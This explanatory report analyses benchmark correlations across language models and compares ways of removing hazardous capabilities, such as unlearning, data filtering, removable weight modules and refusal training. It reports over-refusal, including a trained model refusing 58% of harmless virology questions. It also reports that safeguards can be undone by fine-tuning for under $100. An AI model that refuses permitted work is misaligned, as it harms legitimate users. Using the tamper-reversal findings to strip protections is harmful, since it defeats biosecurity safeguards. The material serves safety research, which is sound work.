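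Researchers often summarise a table of scores with principal component analysis. They first rescale every test to have the same average and spread. They then look for the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining differences while staying uncorrelated with the first. In the simplest case, where *K* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

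$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With five tests and correlations of 0.75, the share is (1 + 3) / 5 = 80%, compared with 20% if the tests were unrelated.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used factor analysis, a related method that separates what the tests have in common from what is specific to each. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository, many of them near-copies, and removed the most similar ones until 591 remained. All correlations among their 12 tests were positive. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also used factor analysis. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used principal components.

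| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share explained by the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All four analyses found one dominant dimension, which is usually stronger than the general factor in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest some methodological reasons for the difference. Models don't get tired, so researchers can give them tests with thousands of questions, and longer tests measure more precisely. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. They also had no tests of spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger common factor.

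Scores also correlate because newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so a sample that covers several years will show high correlations whatever caused the progress. Krakauer removed this effect by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysing how far each model fell above or below it. The first component's share dropped from 90% to 77%, so models that were good for their age on one test still tended to be good for their age on the others.

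In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor also rose with model size. Its correlation with the number of weights was 0.54, and the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion weights. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests that the first component in analyses like these largely reflects model size. A developer that builds a bigger model and trains it on more data of every kind will raise all the scores at once. As with people, the correlations would then be weak evidence about whether training in one skill improves another.

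Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the main dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

If a developer stops training for one ability, the two worlds should produce different results. In a purely contingent world, Opus 5 should have gained little at cyber tasks. In a purely deep world, it should have matched Mythos 5 at exploits, since the two models have the same general score. Neither happened, which suggests a mixture.

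A single index can easily conceal this kind of unevenness. Anthropic's index is a version of one that Epoch AI built, which estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark along with an ability for each model. A standard formula for such an index is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(C-D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above it should score 88%. Because *C* is one number, the formula has no way to represent a model that is excellent at finding flaws and mediocre at exploiting them. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can get a low index score while being very capable in its own field.

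### What the second dimension shows

After accounting for the first component, Epoch AI found a second one of borderline significance. Tests of computer use and office work had positive weights on it, while tests of vision and very hard mathematics had negative weights. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

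Epoch AI connects this with Anthropic's focus on programming and on agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Without extra investment, those skills didn't make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The analysis covers models up to about GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and companies' priorities may have changed since then.

Claudiness must give some tests negative weights, because it is perpendicular to the first component, which gives every test a positive weight. A negative weight for mathematics means that these models were worse at mathematics than their overall level would predict. They could still have been better at it than every Claude model before them, so the method can't show a trade-off in which practice with agents made the models worse at mathematics.

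The same problem affects one of Krakauer's results. He removed the first component from the scores of his 19 models and found that 7 of the 10 correlations between tests became negative, with an average of −0.24. He describes a similar pattern in a smaller set of tests as a trade-off structure. But removing the first component from five tests with nearly equal weights is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. The five remainders then have to add up to zero, so a high one forces others down. If they vary equally, their average correlation must be

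$$-\frac{1}{K-1} = -\frac{1}{4} = -0.25$$

The result is therefore almost exactly what the arithmetic would produce without any trade-off at all.

Scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated (0.59), as did scores in school arithmetic and programming (0.53). The skills in each pair may help each other, or developers may tend to train for them together.

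Krakauer also reports that the main dimension has weakened. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models from the period when companies began to train models for long reasoning. More specialised training could explain the decline, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish it. The best models had also come close to full marks on some of the older tests, leaving small, partly random differences that correlate poorly with other scores.

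### What got worse

New versions of Claude have usually improved on nearly all of Anthropic's tests, but each has done worse on a few. On factual questions answered from memory, Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its rate of false answers was also 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points, Opus 5 left about 17 fewer questions in every 100 unanswered.

This probably reflects a change in the model's default behavior. The model had more knowledge and also guessed more readily. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, still improved. But a model that declines to answer when unsure may be more useful to someone who can't check the answers. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

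Opus 5's result on a forecasting task looks more like a real loss of capability. It predicted a series of numbers with an error of 5.68, compared with 4.78 for Opus 4.7 and 4.51 for Mythos 5. It beat Opus 4.7 on the other four tasks for which Anthropic lists both scores. However, Anthropic gives only one forecasting score per model, without a margin of error, and ran the task on an earlier version of Opus 5. With dozens of tests in the document, one or two such declines could also be due to chance.

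Some losses are reversed in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take over the model's task. Two months later, Opus 5's largest gains in the tests of agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. Whatever caused the earlier decline, reversing it didn't require making the model less capable.

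An improvement can also look like a regression to users. Opus 4.7 followed instructions more precisely than earlier models, which had interpreted them loosely or skipped parts. Anthropic warned customers that their old prompts might give unexpected results because the model would follow them literally. A company that reused its prompts unchanged could have concluded that the model had become worse.

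Other regressions are in behavior, and they count as side effects by the definition used for enhancement drugs. Opus 4.7 was more inclined to give overly detailed advice on reducing the harm from illegal drugs, and Opus 5 was slightly more condescending towards users than the models Anthropic compared it with.

### Why released models reveal little about causes

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's size, architecture, training data or training methods, any of which may have changed since Opus 4.8. If programming improves and forecasting gets worse, one change may have caused both, or the developer may have added programming problems and, separately, dropped some forecasting data.

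General progress can also hide a trade-off. Suppose a larger model scores 10 points higher than the previous version on every test, and extra training in programming then lowers its translation score by 4. Translation is still 6 points higher than in the previous version, so a comparison of the two releases shows only improvement. A lack of regressions in released models is therefore weaker evidence against trade-offs than the same result in a fine-tuning experiment, where the starting model stays fixed.

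Selection can also hide trade-offs, because a developer can train several versions, discard those with obvious losses and release the best one. Customers then see only the trade-offs that the developer failed to avoid or considered acceptable, and don't learn how many others it avoided.

Anthropic could settle much of this for cyber skills by training two copies of the same model, one on cyber tasks and one on an equal amount of other work. The difference in their exploit scores would measure the effect of leaving out the cyber tasks. Comparing their scores in ordinary programming would show whether leaving those tasks out also weakens a skill Anthropic wants to keep.

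## Experiments on removing one capability, and what else is lost

Leaving cyber tasks out of training didn't stop Opus 5 from getting much better at exploits. Researchers have tried stronger measures, such as filtering a subject out of the pretraining text, training a finished model to forget it, or confining knowledge of it to weights that they later delete. A developer can also leave the capability in the model and limit who may use it.

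### Boosting in reverse

Removal is the mirror image of boosting. A small training step that improves task A changes the loss on task B by about −*h*(*g_A* · *g_B*). To make the model worse at A, a developer moves the weights the opposite way, so the sign flips:

$$\Delta L_A \approx h\,|g_A|^2, \qquad \Delta L_B \approx h\,(g_A\cdot g_B)$$

Dividing the second by the first gives the damage to B for each unit of A that the model loses:

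$$\frac{\Delta L_B}{\Delta L_A} \approx \frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{|g_A|^2}$$

Suppose *g_A* is (1, 0) and *g_B* is (0.6, 0.8). The ratio is 0.6, so raising A's loss by 0.1 raises B's by 0.06. Lowering A's loss by 0.1 would lower B's by the same 0.06, so the abilities most at risk from removing A are the ones that would have gained from boosting it. If learning about dangerous viruses makes a model better at vaccine research, then removing that knowledge should make it worse at vaccine research.

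Such overlap is common in dual-use subjects, which have both helpful and harmful applications. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives three reasons: harmful and harmless work use the same technical vocabulary, a model's early layers process both in much the same way, and single neurons help represent many unrelated concepts.

### A direct test of entanglement

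Researchers call this sharing of internal structure "entanglement", and had long suspected it makes removing one capability more damaging to others. Earlier experiments varied the data or the removal method, which left other explanations open. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead varied the model in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*.

They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. For part of the training, those articles could change only a small set of weights reserved for them. This restriction covered 0% of the training in the first model and 100% in the sixth, rising in steps of 20 percentage points. The longer it lasted, the more the models' internal activity for biology differed from their activity for other subjects, on all three measures used.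 Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the models in effect formed two groups, one in which biology was entangled with other subjects and one in which it was separate.

The team then tried to make every model forget biology with three existing methods. Weighted gradient ascent trains a model to predict biology badly and everything else well. Leaving out the weighting, it minimises

$$L = L_{\text{other}} - \lambda\,L_{\text{biology}}$$

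where *λ* sets how strongly to push for forgetting. Weight divergence regularisation trains only on the other subjects while rewarding the model for moving its weights far from their starting values. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activity on biology text and holds it steady on other text.

To make the comparison fair, the team compared the models after equal forgetting, when each one's loss on biology had risen by 0.4. A rise of that size means the probability a model gives to the correct next word has typically fallen by a third, since e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67. Under weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the loss on other subjects had risen about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the most entangled one. Under weight divergence regularisation, the rise was smaller by a factor of 1.3, and the margins of error overlapped.

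RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so the fourfold difference under RMU is small in absolute terms. One of the entangled models also did as well under RMU as the separated ones. The team repeated the unlearning five times for each setting but describes only one trained model at each level of separation, so chance variation in the original training could explain this exception. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are closer to biology, the separated models again lost less under two of the methods, but the RMU results were unclear.

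Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training could have changed something besides entanglement. Their experiment is still the best available evidence that shared structure causes collateral damage, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models. It also suggests that a developer can limit the damage years before anyone decides to remove a subject. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) proposes doing this routinely by sorting the training text into subjects and keeping the subjects in separate blocks of weights.

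### Making a trained model forget

Commercial models are much larger than the ones in that experiment, and nobody trained them to keep subjects apart. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) tried unlearning on five assistants with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. They measured harmless knowledge with questions on biology, virology and subjects outside science.

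RMU lowered the largest Qwen model's score on the hazardous questions from 79.2% to 22.9%, about the score expected from guessing, and its score on the harmless questions from 79.7% to 72.7%. The two smaller Qwen models lost seven or eight points on the harmless questions. A Llama model and a Phi model lost 20 and 21, even though they kept more of the hazardous knowledge than the largest Qwen model did. Another method, which trains the model to make unwanted answers less likely, did worse on both sets of questions, leaving the largest Qwen model with 44.8% on the hazardous ones and 50.3% on the harmless ones.

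The damage was greater when the models had to write their own answers. The original Qwen model answered 34.3% of the harmless virology questions correctly, compared with 24.7% after RMU and 5.4% after the other method. The altered models mostly gave wrong answers rather than refusing, and a wrong answer may be worse for a student than a refusal.

Those tests use separate questions for harmful and harmless knowledge. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) instead used a benchmark of 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity. Each pair contains a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept. Kale and Harris taught both uses to models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, then tried to remove only the harmful ones.

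With gradient ascent, the harmless uses went too. These scores for the largest model measure how closely its answers match the reference answers, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Version of the 32-billion-parameter model | Harmful questions | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| After learning both uses | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| After unlearning the harmful uses | 0.08 | 0.12 |

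After unlearning, the model did much worse on the harmless questions than before it learned the pairs, even though the unlearning included practice on harmless examples. The scores depend on matching words, so a good answer in different words also loses points, but rewording alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.68 to 0.12. Kale and Harris tried four methods and found that how well a model separated the two uses depended more on the concept and the model than on the method.

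Ronchetti tries to preserve the harmless uses by finding the directions of internal activity that harmless questions rely on and blocking changes along them. This resembles the subtraction that Sun and colleagues use in safety training. In the relevant layers, 8% of the directions captured 95% of the variation in harmless activity, which left the other 92% available for changes.

Results on four models with 3 billion or 4 billion parameters were mixed. In a Qwen model, the share of harmful requests it complied with fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, with no loss of accuracy on matched harmless questions. In a Gemma model, it fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A version of the method that edits the weights directly, without training, lowered Gemma's score on hazardous cyber questions only from 41.1% to 39.1%. When harmful and harmless uses depend on the same directions, protecting the harmless ones may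 leave too little to remove. The harmless test questions resembled the ones used to choose the protected directions, so the method may protect other harmless uses less well.

Unlearning is the easiest form of removal to undo because it merely masks much of the knowledge. The methods below prevent the main body of weights from learning the subject.

### Filtering the pretraining text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep texts about biological threats out of the training data, so that the model would have nothing to unlearn. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for terms that often appear in such texts and flagged those with two or more. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a gentler version, a small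 language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept many of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions when they couldn't compare the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on questions about 53 other subjects, or on tests of common sense and reading. These tests mostly use short questions with fixed answers, so they are weak evidence about longer tasks. The team also stopped training the unfiltered model when it got half of the public hazardous questions right, so the experiment doesn't show what filtering would do to a model with expert knowledge.

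The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when given a passage that contained the answer. Filtering had removed facts but left the skill of reading about biology, which a model can learn from any science text. If filtering had removed that skill too, the models would probably have lost much more of their harmless abilities.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that the score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would get 25%, so the share of above-chance performance that survived was

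$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The announced 33% reduction is therefore a drop of 2.9 percentage points from a score that was already low. The team found no significant loss in general knowledge, programming, prose, mathematics or natural science. A more aggressive filter hurt chemistry and biology most, as expected from the overlap between subjects. The team describes the model's size only as medium.

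A good filter is also hard to choose in advance. The classifier that did best on invented test documents did badly in practice. When Anthropic's team added it as a second check on suspect documents, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data.

Much of what filters discard is harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, 56% of the documents it flags are harmless.

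Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, waste less training data by removing words and phrases instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, the neighbouring field, and no worse in other sciences or outside science. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering words reduced biology performance less than filtering documents did.

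Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. The largest one predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the figure was about 1/30. A larger model can learn more from medical text, so it loses more when the filter removes that text. But these figures compare each filtered model with an ordinary model of the same size. In later experiments with the same pattern, the larger filtered models were still better at the missing subject than the smaller ones. Developers who rely on filtering should therefore expect some of the capability to return as general ability improves.

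### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering the training data gives a developer a model without knowledge of the sensitive subject, but a hospital or biosecurity laboratory may need a model that has it. Gradient masking aims to provide both models from a single training run. The developer reserves a few weights for the sensitive subject, trains the model on all the data, and deletes those weights in the version for ordinary users.

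Shilov and colleagues tested a version of this on a Wikipedia model with 254 million weights, the same design that Wybitul and colleagues later used. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, which pass information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each word. When the model read a biology article, they calculated the training step as usual and then cancelled the part that would have changed the other weights:

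$$(g_{\text{reserved}},\; g_{\text{other}}) \;\rightarrow\; (g_{\text{reserved}},\; 0)$$

For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model had to train without them. Otherwise, the model could come to depend on those weights for unrelated tasks, and deleting them would make it worse at those tasks.

After the team deleted the reserved weights, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text. It did as well on general subjects as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computing. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, it did worse than a model trained without biology articles but better than one trained without articles on any of these subjects. So it kept some knowledge of the neighbouring fields while learning less biology from them.

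Masking copes better than filtering with articles that nobody has labelled. In a smaller experiment, the team trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. The general weights learned as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

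of the amount that slipped through. Once the reserved weights have started to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes them too. The leak was smaller in larger models, but the largest in this experiment had only 64 million weights.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each layer has a large general part and a small module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

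$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where *E_i* is one of these parts and *m_i* is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The general part always stays on. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of subjects, whereas filtering would need 16 runs.

Each score shows how far through training an ordinary model reached the same performance. A score of 1 matches the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 matches that model halfway through training. In a test on children's stories with 48 topics, the model scored 0.99 on stories about aliens with the module for that topic on. It scored 0.61 on a topic whose module was off, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen the topic. On the general topics it scored 0.94, slightly below the 0.96 for filtering.

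A score of 0.61 is well above zero because all the stories share vocabulary and grammar, so the model can still predict most of a story on a missing topic. Removal here means matching a model that was never trained on the topic, and that model can still predict whatever can be inferred from the rest of its training data.

The same approach worked in models with 800 million parameters, using code in an uncommon programming language and scientific papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. The team trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap on the removed subject grew with model size. Roland and colleagues say that Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, hasn't used the method in its products. They also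 say that they haven't worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant, and that further training could blur the separation.

### Removing viral proteins, and the price of undoing it

Some AI models are trained to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as language models are trained to predict words. Biologists use them to judge how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers often release the weights for anyone to download. Developers can't put a filter or a user check around a downloaded copy, so any protection has to be in the weights.

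*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how well filtering protects such models. The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators published it in October. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Their broadest filter removed 4.8% of the entries.

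The loss was highly selective. The table shows how much the models improved, from the smallest size to the largest, at ranking the effects of mutations. The scores are correlations with laboratory measurements.

| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| Without viral proteins | +0.071 | +0.231 |

As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but nearly as much on other proteins. The models at the two smallest sizes had little skill with viral proteins to lose, and the filter had no significant effect on this task until the models reached 650 million parameters. On another task, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, the largest filtered model was 0.6 percentage points better than the unfiltered one on non-viral proteins.

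This result is expected if knowledge of viral proteins overlaps little with knowledge of other proteins. Training on viral proteins hardly helped with the rest, so leaving them out barely hurt performance on other proteins. The loss on viral proteins varied among virus families. In the largest model, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of it, and several others showed almost none on the mutation task. A filter that looks effective on average may therefore barely reduce a model's ability on a particular virus. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance.

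Someone with the model's weights can undo the removal. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance at every model size, and the computing for the largest model cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might deter people from restoring a very large model. These figures don't include the work of finding suitable data, which is mostly public for proteins but may be harder to obtain in other fields.

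Restoring the skill with viral proteins slightly worsened performance on other proteins. In the 650-million-parameter model, the loss on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, while the loss on viral proteins fell by 0.36 to 0.44, so the gain was more than ten times the damage.

Restoring the lost capability in filtered language models seems to be about as cheap. O'Brien and colleagues say their models resist more than ten times as much tampering as models with earlier safeguards, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing that protection would still cost less than $100. This low cost hardly matters for models whose weights stay on a company's own computers, because ordinary users can't change the weights.

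### Leaving the capability in and restricting access

A company that keeps its weights private can leave a capability in place and control who uses it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, so any difference in what their users can do comes from the safeguards around the model. Fable 5, the version for general use, launched with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

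This doesn't damage the model's capabilities, and the company can reverse it for a trusted customer. But it disadvantages people whose harmless requests look dangerous. Roland and colleagues argue that current controls are too coarse, because access usually applies to a whole account and a whole model. A user gets either the full model or a weaker one.

An average over all users can hide how large that cost is for a few. Suppose a safeguard diverts a share *p* of harmless requests to a weaker model. The loss in success rate is

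$$p\,(s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}})$$

where each *s* is the share of those requests that a model handles well. If the strong model succeeds 90% of the time, the weak one 60%, and the safeguard diverts 1% of requests, users lose 0.3 percentage points on average. A security engineer who has half of her requests diverted loses 15 points. These figures are invented, but they show why a company should report false alarms by profession as well as overall.

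Lee and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse hazardous biology questions and answer others. It then refused 97 of 166 harmless virology questions, or 58%. Its average score on harmless questions fell from 79.7% to 47.9%, a much larger drop than RMU caused. The model presumably still had the knowledge, but it refused too often to be of much use to a virologist. These were exam questions, so the refusal rate doesn't measure how often the safeguards on Fable 5 or any other product block real work.

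The team's own method cut the number of refusals to 33. During training, they put a special marker before hazardous sentences and taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them otherwise. The company never gives the marker to public users, and the protection depends on the company controlling the weights. The model's score on hazardous questions fell to 17.9%, but it still scored 74.2% on the harmless ones.

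The researchers think the model's refusals are more precise because it also learns the answers it must withhold. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that knew more about the hazardous material tended to be better at refusing only hazardous questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

That seems to contradict Rathi and Radford, whose filtered model learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an ordinary one, without refusing everyday requests more often. The two tests required different amounts of knowledge. A model without medical knowledge can still detect that a medical question is unfamiliar, which is enough to distinguish it from a request for a recipe, but distinguishing a dangerous virology question from a harmless one takes some knowledge of virology. Rathi and Radford's results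 fit this explanation, because their filtered models could identify medical text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

So a developer who removes a subject may find it harder to make the model distinguish safe from dangerous requests within that subject. This matters more when the removal is partial, as it was in most of these experiments, than when the model is left knowing too little to be dangerous.

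### Withholding, removing and restricting compared

No experiment has compared all these approaches on the same large model. The table draws on models from 8 million to 32 billion parameters, with different subjects and tests, so it gives a rough guide and not a ranking.

| Approach | Selectivity | Side costs | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Withholding:** filtering the pretraining data | High when subjects share little, as with viral and other proteins | Slight losses in neighbouring fields and no clear loss further away; many harmless documents discarded; a new training run for each version | Harder to undo than unlearning, but for under $100 in the models tested |
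| **Removing:** unlearning after training | Low when harmful and harmless uses share concepts | With RMU, 7 to 21 points on harmless questions; more wrong answers | Lowest, because much of the knowledge survives |
| **Removing:** confining a subject to weights and deleting them | Similar to filtering, and better when labels are incomplete | Equivalent to about 5% of training computing in one small model; must begin in pretraining | Similar to filtering |
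| **Restricting:** training the model to refuse | Low with plain refusal training, which blocked 97 of 166 harmless virology questions; better with a marker, which blocked 33 | Legitimate users lose answers the model could give | The capability remains, so protection depends on the refusals holding |
| **Restricting:** limiting access to a shared model | Depends on how well the company judges requests and users | No loss of capability in the model; harmless requests that look dangerous get weaker answers or none | Lasts only while the company keeps the weights private and its safeguards work |
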